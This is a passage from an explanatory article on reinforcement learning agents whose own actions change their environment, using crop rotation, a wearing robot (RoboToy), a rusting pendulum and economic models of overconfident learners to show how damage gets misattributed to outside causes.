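# Learning agents that change their own environment, and how damage is traced to their decisions

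## Decision processes, changing environments and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Everything outside the agent that responds to its actions is the environment. Most of the theory assumes that the environment obeys fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of each result.

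Real environments often break this assumption, sometimes because of what the agent does. A robot that runs hard wears out its motors. A recommender system that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes what its viewers want to watch. An agent that mistakes such changes for outside events will adapt to them and keep causing them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, economics and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend) have studied how this happens and how to trace the damage to the decisions behind it. They share a vocabulary, which we can introduce with the example of a vegetable bed.

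### Markov decision processes

Every spring a gardener plants either potatoes or clover. Potatoes use up the soil. Clover restores it but gives nothing to eat. Suppose the soil is always either rich or poor, and behaves like this:

| Soil this spring | Crop | Harvest | Soil next spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| rich | potatoes | 10 kg | poor |
| rich | clover | 0 kg | rich |
| poor | potatoes | 4 kg | poor |
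| poor | clover | 0 kg | rich |

The condition of the soil is the state, the choice of crop is the action, the harvest is the reward, and the step from one spring's soil to the next is the transition. Transitions in this garden are certain; in general, each state and action give a probability for every possible next state. A policy specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Potatoes every year" is a policy, and so is "potatoes on rich soil, clover on poor", which amounts to crop rotation.

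The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain γ as the probability that the process continues for another step, so the agent in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, that is ten steps, or ten years if each step is a year.

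Which policy is better can depend on the discount factor, γ. Starting from poor soil, growing potatoes every year returns 4/(1 − γ), while rotation returns 10γ/(1 − γ²), which is higher whenever γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.9, rotation returns 47.4 and potatoes every year return 40. At γ = 0.5, the returns are 6.7 and 8. If a gardener will probably give up the bed soon, which a low γ can represent, growing potatoes every year has the higher return even though it leaves the soil exhausted.

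A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and, usually, a discount factor. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains informally that the state should summarise everything the agent needs to choose well. The standard MDP is also stationary, meaning that P and r do not change over time.

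A gardener can see the colour of the leaves and the size of the last harvest, but not the nutrients in the soil. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Since rich and poor soil may look alike, the agent has to rely on memory. It can keep a record of what it did and saw, or maintain a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state that it revises as evidence comes in. Gazi and colleagues point out that the data will look to an agent inside a POMDP as if the environment depended on history and changed over time, even when the underlying rules are fixed.

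### How a late reward reaches an early action

Planting clover improves the next year's potato harvest, but a learner that judged each crop only by its own harvest would never plant it. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions were responsible for a later outcome. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome. They add that researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of credit.

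The usual stand-in is a value. The value v(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy, and the value q(s, a) of an action is the same expectation when the agent starts with action a. The two fit together:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the next state)

This equation lets a learner correct one estimate using the next, without waiting for the final outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced a family of methods that work this way, whereas earlier methods compared each prediction with the final outcome.

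Suppose a learner rotates its crops, with γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero. It plants potatoes on rich soil and harvests 10 kg, so its estimate for rich soil becomes 10. Next spring the soil is poor and it plants clover, which yields no harvest but leads to rich soil. The estimate for clover on poor soil therefore becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another round raises the estimates to 18.1 for rich soil and 16.3 for clover on poor soil, and they eventually settle at 52.6 and 47.4. (Where harvests vary, a learner moves each estimate only part of the way at a time.) Clover gets a high value, although it yields no harvest, because it leads to soil that does.

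Each round uses numbers stored in the previous round. This works only if states recur and have the same consequences each time.

The learner's choice also depends on how it records the state. Suppose it records every year as "spring", with no entry for soil. Both crops then lead to the same recorded state, so the second term of the equation is identical for both and doesn't affect the comparison. The only difference is this year's harvest, which is 4 or 10 kg for potatoes and nothing for clover. A learner that updates one step at a time in this way will prefer potatoes at every discount factor and after any amount of training. Its arithmetic is correct, but its record leaves out clover's effect on the soil.

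### Passive, active and hybrid change

For the learner without an entry for soil, the environment has changed, because potatoes used to yield 10 kg and now yield 4. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on agents that keep learning throughout their lives, classifies such changes by cause. Passive non-stationarity is change that happens whatever the agent does, as when summers get drier. Active non-stationarity is change caused by the agent's own past actions, as when potatoes exhaust the soil. A garden with both problems is a hybrid case.

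Their formal definition is based on how much the expected value of an environment component f, such as the reward function, changes between two times. The size of this change is |E[f(i, t)] − E[f(i, t′)]|, where i is the component's input. The change is passive if its size is statistically independent of the agent's actions, and active if it depends on them. In hybrid environments, it depends on the agent's actions in some places but not in others.

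In many practical problems, the environment changes partly on its own and partly in response to the agent's actions. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give the example of a system that learns treatment policies from decades of medical records. Over those decades, public health changed partly in response to the treatments doctors offered, while hospitals and equipment changed for other reasons.

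The classification is not always easy to apply. In *Position*, a paper arguing that agents should keep learning after deployment, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) also separate change that the agent induces from change outside its control. They put hardware ageing in the outside group, along with seasons and new regulations. Chandak and colleagues say that a robot's motors wear partly through corrosion and partly through how vigorously the robot has moved, which seems a better description of most machines. A designer who classifies all ageing as external makes the learner's mistake before any learning starts, by treating wear the agent causes as outside its control.

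Data are not always enough to determine whether an agent's own decisions caused the damage. If a gardener plants potatoes for twenty years and the harvest shrinks every year, exhausted soil and drier summers explain the decline equally well. To tell them apart, the gardener needs to plant clover for some years, or compare with a neighbour who did.

The label also depends on what the designer has put into the state. Behdin and colleagues' main example of agent-induced change is a system that learns as it operates, which the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the supply of cars and so the matches available later. But if the state includes the position of every car, this change is an ordinary transition in an MDP with fixed rules.

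### The hidden-state objection

One could object more generally that an environment's rules never change, and only seem to because the state description leaves something out. If the description included the soil, the wear on the motor, or the viewer's tastes, the rules would stay the same.

This is mathematically correct. Khetarpal and colleagues show it for rules that vary with time. Replacing the state s with the pair (s, t), and treating the clock t as unobserved, gives a POMDP with fixed rules. When the change depends on past actions, the clock alone may not be enough, but the complete history is. Gazi and colleagues note that one can always define the state as everything that has happened so far, which makes the process Markov by construction. "Wear" is a convenient summary of part of that history.

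In the garden example, the rewriting also solves the practical problem. Last year's crop fully determines this year's soil, so a learner that remembers that crop knows the whole state, and ordinary value updates are then enough. But this case is easy because the missing variable has only two settings, the learner can work it out exactly from memory, and both settings recur within a couple of years.

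A complete history never recurs, because it grows with every step, and neither does a state that includes a clock. The learner will therefore never look up an estimate stored under such a state. The value updates described above need both fixed rules and recurring states, but the rewriting makes the rules fixed only by preventing states from recurring. A learner can generalise from one history to others that resemble it, but then somebody must supply an assumption about which resemblances matter. Most of the difficulty then lies in choosing that assumption.

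Using a compact variable such as wear avoids having to track an endless history, but Chandak and colleagues point out that past observations are often not enough to infer a hidden variable, especially when the data come from a policy other than the one under study. Even with a correct forecast of the variable, one would still need to know how performance depends on it, including at levels of wear not yet observed.

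The agent also has only one run, whereas programs that learn board games start afresh after every game and can lose a million times. Methods that learn from a single unbroken stream of experience assume ergodicity instead of relying on fresh starts. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that a process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over very many parallel runs. An MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, which is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other and the chain does not get trapped in a cycle. States that the agent cannot leave break ergodicity, and transition rules that drift over time can also break it.

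Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes on average 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

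Chandak and colleagues consider joining an agent's whole experience into one long POMDP, as the objection recommends. They set the idea aside because the available methods would need ergodicity, and in their medical example nobody can revisit past years. Losing ergodicity is serious because, according to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), proofs that a learner will do well in an MDP typically assume either regular resets or that any state is reachable from any other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why some such assumption is necessary. An untried action might lead to very high reward or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it.

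In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) accept that the agent can never go back. They propose judging it by how well it acts in the situations it has actually reached, compared with other ways of acting from there. This needs no resets and very few assumptions. But as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* observes, a standard of this type ignores whether another policy would have led to better situations. A gardener whose topsoil has washed away could score perfectly by doing as well as possible with the remaining gravel, so the score doesn't measure what the gardener's choices did to the bed.

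The hidden-state objection is therefore correct but of limited use. It shows that a learner needs some record that can reflect how its actions affect the environment. It does not guarantee that the learner can find the right variable or will go through enough repetitions to learn from it.

### Responding to actions and responding to the policy

Some environments respond to what an agent is disposed to do, whether or not it has done it yet. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know the day's style, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars rarely take risks and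 start cutting them off. The daily experiment correctly measured the effect of careful actions but missed the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

When the environment's dynamics depend on the agent's policy π, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) becomes P(s′ | s, a, π). *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses M(π) for the decision process that results when an agent deploys π. The conventional MDP is the special case in which M(π) is the same for every policy.

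A hidden state can also account for some of this. If other drivers form their opinion by watching the cars, the cars' reputation is a variable built up by past actions, much like wear, and the change is active in the sense of Khetarpal and colleagues. If they form it by reading about the cars beforehand, they can respond before the first car has left the factory, and a log of the car's past actions will not contain the cause of that response.

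## A robot that wears out its own motors

Chandak and colleagues illustrate active non-stationarity with an invented problem called RoboToy. A robot has one task a day and can do it by walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes sooner and earns 10, but it wears down the motors, which lowers the reward for both gaits from the next day on.

They say only that returns fall by a small factor α, between 0 and 1, and give no formula. A natural reading is that each day of running multiplies every later return by 1 − α and that the motors never recover. With α = 0.05, a robot that runs on its first day can earn 9.50 by running or 7.60 by walking on its second. (If each run subtracted a fixed amount from both gaits instead, the figures below would change, but running would still earn more than walking on any given day.)

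### When walking pays

Over n days, a robot that always runs earns 10 + 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + … + 10 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = 200 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), while one that always walks earns 8n.

| Day | Runner's return that day | Runner's total | Walker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8.15 | 45.2 | 40 |
| 10 | 6.30 | 80.3 | 80 |
| 11 | 5.99 | 86.2 | 88 |
| 20 | 3.77 | 128.3 | 160 |
| 30 | 2.26 | 157.1 | 240 |

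The runner's daily return drops below the walker's on day 6, but its total return stays higher until day 10, so anyone who stopped the trial after a week would conclude that running is better.

Over 30 days, the best plan uses both gaits, with all the walking first. Swapping a run with a walk that follows it leaves the motors in the same condition at the end and spares the walk from the damage. Wear also matters less as the end approaches. The first run after a spell of walking earns 10, the next 9.50, and the fifth 8.15, and each replaces a day of walking that would have earned 8. A sixth run would earn only 7.74, so the robot should walk for 25 days and run for the last 5, for a total of about 245.

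With no fixed end and a discount factor γ, we can work out what a single run costs. Every later return shrinks by the fraction α. If the robot otherwise walks forever, those later returns are worth 8γ/(1 − γ) today, which is 72 at γ = 0.9. One run therefore gains 2 and loses 72α, so it pays only if α is below 2/72, or about 0.028. In general, walking is better when

α > (1 − γ)/(4γ)

Comparing the two fixed policies gives the same threshold. Always walking returns 8/(1 − γ), and always running returns 10/(1 − γ(1 − α)). At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05 these are 80 and about 69. At γ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.25, so a robot that discounts the future this heavily should run even if each run reduces all later returns by a fifth.

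### How a tracking learner goes wrong

A tracking learner follows whichever policy is currently best and treats all change as external. Chandak and colleagues argue that such a learner would run every day and make the damage worse.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind, Prognosticator, for environments that drift. The method first estimates how much reward a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode. A different policy usually chose the actions in those episodes, so the method uses importance sampling, which reweights the recorded rewards by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions. It then fits a curve to these estimates as a function of episode number alone, extends the curve to forecast future reward, and adjusts the policy to raise that forecast. The paper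 states that the method assumes past actions do not affect how the environment changes. Yet its opening example is a driving system whose tyres wear out, and hard braking and cornering make tyres wear faster.

Suppose we make the problem easier for a tracking learner in RoboToy by giving it, every evening, the amount each gait would have earned that day. The learner runs on day 1, when the figures are 10 for running and 8 for walking. Running earns more, so it runs again on day 2, and the figures fall to 9.50 and 7.60. It estimates that conditions are getting worse by 5% a day and forecasts 9.03 and 7.22 for day 3. The forecast for running is still 25% higher, so it runs and earns 9.03. For day 4 it forecasts 8.57 and 6.86, runs again, and earns 8.57 as forecast.

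By day 30 the robot is earning 2.26 a day, and all the learner's forecasts have come true, so no prediction error has prompted it to revise its explanation. But the forecasts were correct only because the robot kept running. If it had walked on day 3, running on day 4 would have earned 9.03 instead of 8.57. The learner never compared those two outcomes because its forecast uses the date and leaves out what the robot does in the meantime.

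A more accurate forecasting method would not fix this. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) improves on Prognosticator by using regularities such as weekdays, seasons and holidays. That suits a music service whose listeners want different songs at weekends. But in its model, expected reward depends on the situation, the time and the current action, not on earlier actions. Given records from a robot that runs instead of walking, a method like this can at best estimate the reward for walking next month if the robot keeps running until then.

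The learner's mistake would be harmless if the robot were certain to keep running, because it would lose 5% a day whatever the cause. Chandak and colleagues point out that predicting the future performance of the policy that produced the data does not require separating active from passive change. The cause matters when comparing that policy with another. In one of their simulations, performance declines slowly over 2,000 episodes under a policy that mostly walks, then faster under a policy that runs more often. Extending the earlier trend would miss the faster decline, which the paper's estimator, OPEN, is designed to predict.

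A designer who knew α could correct the learner by changing its reward, but α is hard to find. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a run with new motors reduces later returns by 0.05 × 72 = 3.6, and this loss shrinks proportionally as the motors wear. Subtracting the loss from the reward for running leaves 6.4 when the motors are new, and even a tracking learner would then walk.

### Why more running does not reveal the cause

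Suppose the learner now considers both explanations. Let δ be the fraction of performance the robot loses each day through age, and α the fraction it loses with each run. After t days, n of them spent running, its condition is

(1 − δ)ᵗ × (1 − α)ⁿ

If the robot runs every day, then n = t, and the expression becomes ((1 − δ)(1 − α))ᵗ. We can tell from the data that (1 − δ)(1 − α) is 0.95, but not how much of the loss comes from each cause. A regression with days and runs as separate inputs fails because the two columns are identical. Another thousand days of daily runs would make the estimate of 0.95 more precise, but wouldn't help separate the two causes.

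The right decision depends on that division. If age causes the whole loss, the robot should run every day, since walking would save nothing. If running causes it, the robot should walk. At γ = 0.9 the choice changes when α is about 0.033, which is well within the range the data allow. (This is higher than the 0.028 found earlier because ageing also shrinks the future returns that walking would protect.)

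*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows how this happens inside a learner's calculations, in an economic setting. The learner observes an outcome equal to a background level, plus an effect proportional to its action, plus noise, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a surprise, it changes its estimate of the action's effect in proportion to the gap between its latest action and the average of its past ones, with its starting beliefs counted as extra observations. If there is no gap, it leaves that estimate unchanged and attributes the whole surprise to the background level. In RoboToy, the outcome would be the overnight loss and the background level would be ageing. The more days in a row the robot has run, the more of an unexpected loss this learner would attribute to ageing.

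Control engineers face the same difficulty. In a linear system, the next state is A times the current state plus B times the controller's input, plus noise. A describes how the machine behaves by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. If the controller always sets its input to K times the state, the next state is (A + BK) times the current one, plus noise. The records then determine A + BK, but not A and B separately. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains that the true parameters cannot be recovered under any fixed rule of this form, which is why engineers add small random disturbances to the input. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that steer linear systems using noisy measurements. It reports that even a nearly optimal policy may fail to produce the data needed to find the best one, and its remedy is also to add a probing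 signal.

### What varied behaviour can reveal

In RoboToy, where returns have no noise, a single day of walking could show whether running or age caused a robot's earlier losses. If performance is unchanged the next morning, the cause was running, and if it has dropped by another 5%, the cause was age. A robot that has been running gives up a fifth of one day's return to do this test. A robot that has always walked loses more by testing. Its past returns show that age does no damage, but it has no data on wear from running and can get that data only by running, which causes wear. With α = 0.05, a trial run on the first of 30 days adds 2 to that day's return but lowers the return on each of the other 29 days by 0.4, or 11.6 in all.

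When returns are noisy, the robot needs many such days, and their order matters. If it walks for a month and then runs for a month, a faster decline in the second month could be caused by running or by ageing that speeds up as machines get older. Mixing the two gaits at random throughout both months would make ageing a much less plausible explanation for any difference between them.

To detect the wear, the learner must also compare what a given gait would earn from one day to the next. That amount stays the same after a walk and drops by 5% after a run. Comparing the average earnings of the two gaits can hide the damage. Suppose the robot alternates for ten days, starting with a walk. Its five running days earn 9.05 on average and its five walking days 7.24, so the averages still favour running by a quarter. The damage doesn't show in this comparison because each run lowers earnings on later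 walking and running days by the same proportion.

This problem could affect real trials too. Before releasing its driver-matching system worldwide, Lyft used switchback experiments, which Behdin and colleagues describe as alternating between policies in live operation to measure their effects. Alternating provides the variation that a fixed policy lacks. But if one policy does lasting damage, the other then operates in the damaged environment, and comparing their average results can miss the harm.

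Idle periods are particularly useful for separating ageing from wear in machines that undergo both. *SAGE* (2026), a model of battery ageing for simulated power grids, adds together two kinds of lost capacity. Calendar ageing accumulates with time, and cycle ageing with the energy the battery delivers. While the battery is idle, it loses capacity only through calendar ageing. The operator can still affect this loss, for example by leaving the battery full all winter, because calendar ageing is faster when the battery is hot or highly charged.

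### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues built a test problem that resembles RoboToy but calls for the opposite response. In their Rusting Pendulum, an agent must apply torque, or turning force, to swing up and balance a rod hinged at one end. The agent observes the rod's position and speed, and its reward is closest to zero when the rod is upright and still. Friction at the hinge increases during the experiment.

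The paper describes the problem as wear and tear, but in its equations friction grows roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise, regardless of the torque applied or the distance swung. Friction would increase just as quickly in a pendulum that hung motionless, so the change is passive.

The experiment compared an agent that never stops learning with frozen copies of its policy, saved every 30,000 steps. Each ran for 250,000 steps without resets. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting pendulum, their performance deteriorated because they had been trained at low friction and had not learned the larger torques needed later, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs, although individual runs varied considerably.

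Tracking is the right response here. Every policy will face the same friction at step 200,000, so the agent loses nothing by adapting to the current friction. Tracking is also right in a variant that Chandak and colleagues call RoboToy-Passive, where the rewards for walking and running fluctuate regardless of what the robot does.

The result would not carry over to a hinge that wore with use. If each push added friction in proportion to its torque, the learner would push harder as the hinge stiffened, and the extra force would stiffen it further. The learner might still outperform the frozen copies for a long time, and a graph of its rewards might look much like the published one. To find out whether the learner was shortening the hinge's life, an experimenter would have to compare it with an agent that pushed more gently from the start.

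Other recent work on worn machines also focuses on adapting to damage. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) presents a forgetting mechanism for learners in industrial systems that drift. In one example, the bearings and rollers of carts wear at different rates because some carts are used more than others. Discarding outdated estimates can help a controller cope with a worn cart. But if the controller also chooses which cart to send, forgetting gives it no reason to spread the work across the carts.

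Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, trained simulated robots to estimate how much strength remained in each joint and to shift effort away from weak ones. When Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked on flat ground with damaged joints, this method achieved an average return of 52.1, compared with 14.9 for a controller trained without damage and 16.9 for one trained with damage but without the strength estimates. The simulator set the damage and usually held it constant throughout an episode, so no movement could make a joint weaker. On a physical robot, shifting the load to the healthy joints might wear those out next, and a policy trained in this simulator could not have learned that.

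## Learners who blame the world for their own results

A robot misreads its own results if it attributes damage from running to age. In economics, *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a similar error in people. In the model, a person overrates their own ability, so they keep finding fault with their circumstances, and each attempt to adapt to those circumstances makes their results worse.

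### An overconfident manager

In each period t the agent takes an action e and observes an output q:

qₜ = Q(eₜ, a, φ) + εₜ

Here a is the agent's ability, φ is an outside factor such as a colleague's talent, and ε is random noise that averages zero. Output rises with both a and φ. The agent's true ability is A, but the agent is certain that it is a higher number, ã, and never revises this belief. The agent doesn't know the outside factor's true value, Φ, and learns about it from output using Bayes' rule. In each period, the agent takes the action that looks best for that period.

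In the version that is easiest to follow, output is

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

where L is a penalty for an action that does not match the outside factor. The penalty is zero for a perfect match and grows by less than one unit for each unit of mismatch. The agent sees the output but not the penalty.

Suppose a manager has to decide how much freedom to give her team, and the right amount equals the team's talent. Output is her ability plus the team's talent, minus half the gap between the team's freedom and its talent. (The theorems need a smoother penalty, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.) Her ability and the team's talent are both 10, but she believes her ability is 12. She starts with the correct view of her team and gives it 10 units of freedom, so she expects an output of 22 but gets 20. Since she will not doubt herself, she looks for a level of talent that would explain the shortfall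 and finds 8.67, because 12 + 8.67 − 0.67 = 20. She cuts the team's freedom to 8.67, which creates a real mismatch and lowers output.

The table applies if she keeps each setting long enough for the noise to average out, then bases her view of the team on the latest results.

| Freedom given | Output she expects | Output she gets | Her new estimate of the team's talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 22.00 | 20.00 | 8.67 |
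| 8.67 | 20.67 | 19.33 | 7.78 |
| 7.78 | 19.78 | 18.89 | 7.19 |
| 7.19 | 19.19 | 18.59 | 6.79 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 6.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 6.00 |

The process stops at 6, where she gets exactly what she expects. Being free to act on what she learned made both her beliefs and her results worse. If a rule had fixed the team's freedom at 10, she would still have underrated the team, at 8.67, but output would have stayed at 20.

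A harsher penalty for mismatch makes her choose worse, even though it should give her a stronger reason to choose well. If the penalty is 0.8 of the mismatch, she ends up believing that the team has no talent and output falls to 12, so overrating herself by 2 lowers output by 8. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the loss can be any multiple of the original error.

Underrating herself does much less damage. Suppose she believes her ability is 8, and the penalty is again half the mismatch. Her first output of 20 beats the 18 she expected, so she raises her estimate of the team to 14 and gives it too much freedom. Output drops to 18 when she expected 22, so she lowers her estimate to 11.33, where she expects 19.33 and gets it. She loses only 0.67, and for output of this form the loss is always smaller than the amount by which the agent underrates itself. A badly chosen action lowers output,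 which looks like evidence of a weaker team, so it reinforces an overconfident manager's underestimate of the team but reduces an underconfident manager's overestimate.

### When the error does harm

The loop occurs when ability and the outside factor shift the best action in opposite directions. For example, a manager should delegate less if she is more able, but more if her team is more able. The loop also occurs when the best action depends much less on ability than on the outside factor.

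The error is harmless in the long run if output depends only on some combination of the two. Suppose the manager chooses how hard to work, and only the group's total ability matters. She may think she contributes 12 and the team 8, but the total of 20 is right, so she works the right amount. In RoboToy, knowing the total daily loss was not enough, because the choice of gait depended on how much of the loss came from running.

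Once the manager has settled, checking her forecasts will not expose her mistake, because her forecast errors have exactly the distribution she expects from noise, as Heidhues and colleagues show. She would need to keep trying a different action to discover the mistake. If she gave the team 10 units of freedom again, she would expect an output of 16 and get 20. A talent estimate of 8.67 would fit that result but not the 18 she gets at 6 units, so no single estimate would fit both.

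*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) considers an agent who compares her model with a rival and switches if the rival fits the data better by a set margin. A wrong model can survive against every rival, including the true one, if it leads the agent to actions whose results it predicts perfectly and she starts with beliefs close enough to that outcome. Even then, survival is not certain. In a variant of the overconfidence problem, Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to survive such comparisons.

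The outside factor in the 2018 model is fixed. The team's talent stays at 10, and only the manager's estimate of it falls. If she restored the team's freedom, output would return to 20 at once. The model therefore explains misattribution but not how an agent changes its environment. Some of the paper's real-life illustrations probably involve both. In one, a manager tightens control over a disappointing employee, which undermines the employee's motivation. If that motivation does not recover when the manager loosens control, her low opinion of the employee has become partly true.

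### Laboratory tests

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the model on 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. The men took an IQ test, and a week later the researchers used a series of paid choices to find out where each man thought he ranked. In each round of the main task, a man had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After a guess he saw a score, with a little noise added:

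20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × |guess − number|)

Rank is the subject's true position in the test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula has the same form as the manager's output, with 0.48 in place of one half. The researchers supplied tables for working out the hidden number from a score and any rank the subject assumed. A subject who knew his own rank could find the number after one guess. If he overrated himself, he would infer too low a number from his score.

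Before the task, 79 men overrated their rank by an average of about 29 percentage points, and 79 underrated theirs by about 20. The other 13 were right. The overconfident men's guesses averaged 3.7 below the true number on the second attempt, 4.2 below on the third and 4.5 below on the fourth. The underconfident men's guesses averaged 3.1 above it on the second attempt and 1.6 above on the fourth. Both patterns match the theory, although the overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than predicted.

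In this experiment, most of the overconfident men's error came from misattributing the first score, before their own mistaken guesses could affect the feedback. To isolate the loop, the researchers ran half the rounds with scores that ignored every guess after the first. In those rounds, the error stopped growing after the second guess. Compared with those rounds, genuine feedback lowered the overconfident men's guesses by a further 1.19 between the second and fourth attempts, two thirds of the predicted amount, so the loop did add to the error.

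The effects were smaller partly because the men did reconsider their ability, which the model rules out. The overconfident group's average bias fell from 29 to 17 points during the task. Pride seems to have slowed this correction. The researchers ran the same task with 155 other men, whose scores depended on a stranger's rank. Of those who overrated the stranger, 27% held accurate beliefs by the end, compared with 18% of those who had overrated themselves. The final guesses of the men who overrated themselves were also, on average, 1.14 further from the true number than those of the men who overrated the stranger.

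*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) reports weaker effects in a task closer to ordinary work. The researchers analysed 189 people recruited online, who each took five verbal reasoning quizzes of eight questions. A computer credited only half of the correct answers. The subjects knew that it rejected a fixed share, but not how large, and they saw only their total mark. After each quiz they bid for the chance to take another in which every correct answer would be credited. The researchers used the bids to estimate how many correct answers the subjects thought they could give, and from that the share they thought the computer was crediting.

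In the researchers' statistical model, the overconfident subjects' estimate of this share fell by about 0.01 per round, or 0.05 over the whole experiment. In a direct comparison, their estimates were not significantly lower in the fifth round than in the first, although they were about 0.04 lower in each of rounds two to four. Overconfident subjects also cut their time on a quiz by 14 seconds more per round than the others did, but the standard error was 9 seconds, so this is weak evidence that they were trying less hard. There was no clear effect on the other subjects' beliefs, but there were only 40 of these subjects.

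Another weakness of the method is that the researchers divided each subject's mark by the score implied by the bid. A subject who tried less hard and got a lower mark would therefore seem to have lost faith in the marker, even if the bid had not changed.

### Crediting the wrong day

A learner can judge its own ability correctly and still be wrong about how long its actions take to have an effect. Three weeks after several American states reopened during the Covid-19 pandemic, cases had fallen, and many people thought reopening was safe. Cases surged six to eight weeks after reopening. In *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, Li and Pei (2020) study an agent who believes that each outcome reflects the action taken k′ periods earlier, when it really reflects the action taken k* periods earlier.

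This error does no lasting harm if the agent settles on one action. When today's action is the same as yesterday's, crediting the result to the wrong day still credits it to the right action. The agent then gathers correct evidence about that action, so it cannot settle permanently on a bad one.

Problems arise when the agent keeps switching between actions. One of the paper's examples works like a machine with two levers and a light that turns red, blue or gold after each pull. Only gold earns a reward. Lever A gives blue 97% of the time and gold 2%, while lever B gives red 98% of the time and gold 1%, so A is better. But the light always shows the result of the previous pull, and the player thinks it shows the current one.

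She considers the truth about the levers, which she initially thinks unlikely, and two false theories:

- The red theory is that the light is red about two thirds of the time whichever lever she pulls, and that A pays more.
- The blue theory is that the light is blue about two thirds of the time whichever lever she pulls, and that B pays more.

If she pulls A several times, the blue lights support the blue theory, so she switches to B. The red lights that follow support the red theory, so she switches back to A. If the two theories start with roughly equal support, she typically pulls each lever three times before switching.

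Each time she pulls the same lever again, the odds on the truth rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3 against both the red theory and the blue theory. But when she switches from A to B, she sees A's blue light and credits it to B. Under the true theory, B gives blue only 1% of the time, so the odds on the truth fall by a factor of about 33 against the red theory and 66 against the blue one. Switching back lowers them by a similar amount. Over a full cycle of six pulls, the odds on the truth typically fall about a hundredfold, and she keeps pulling the worse lever half the time.

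Li and Pei prove that in other cases the agent can take the best action arbitrarily rarely. These losses can still occur when the agent learns about the delay, if the true delay is not among the possibilities it considers.

Their reassuring result about settled actions does not apply to wear. It assumes that an outcome depends on one past action or, in an extension, on a weighted average of recent actions, but damage accumulates. A RoboToy robot that has settled on running still damages its motors every day. The result also assumes that every action produces evidence that can distinguish between the competing theories, which is often untrue.

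### A rule that removes its own evidence

Kaji and colleagues drop that second assumption and find that a settled action can then make a mistake permanent. Their agent is neither falsely certain about its ability nor wrong about timing. The outcome is again y = α + βx + ε, where α is a background level, βx is an effect proportional to the action x, and ε is noise. The agent starts out considering all values of α and β possible, updates its beliefs correctly, and chooses x by a fixed rule based on those beliefs.

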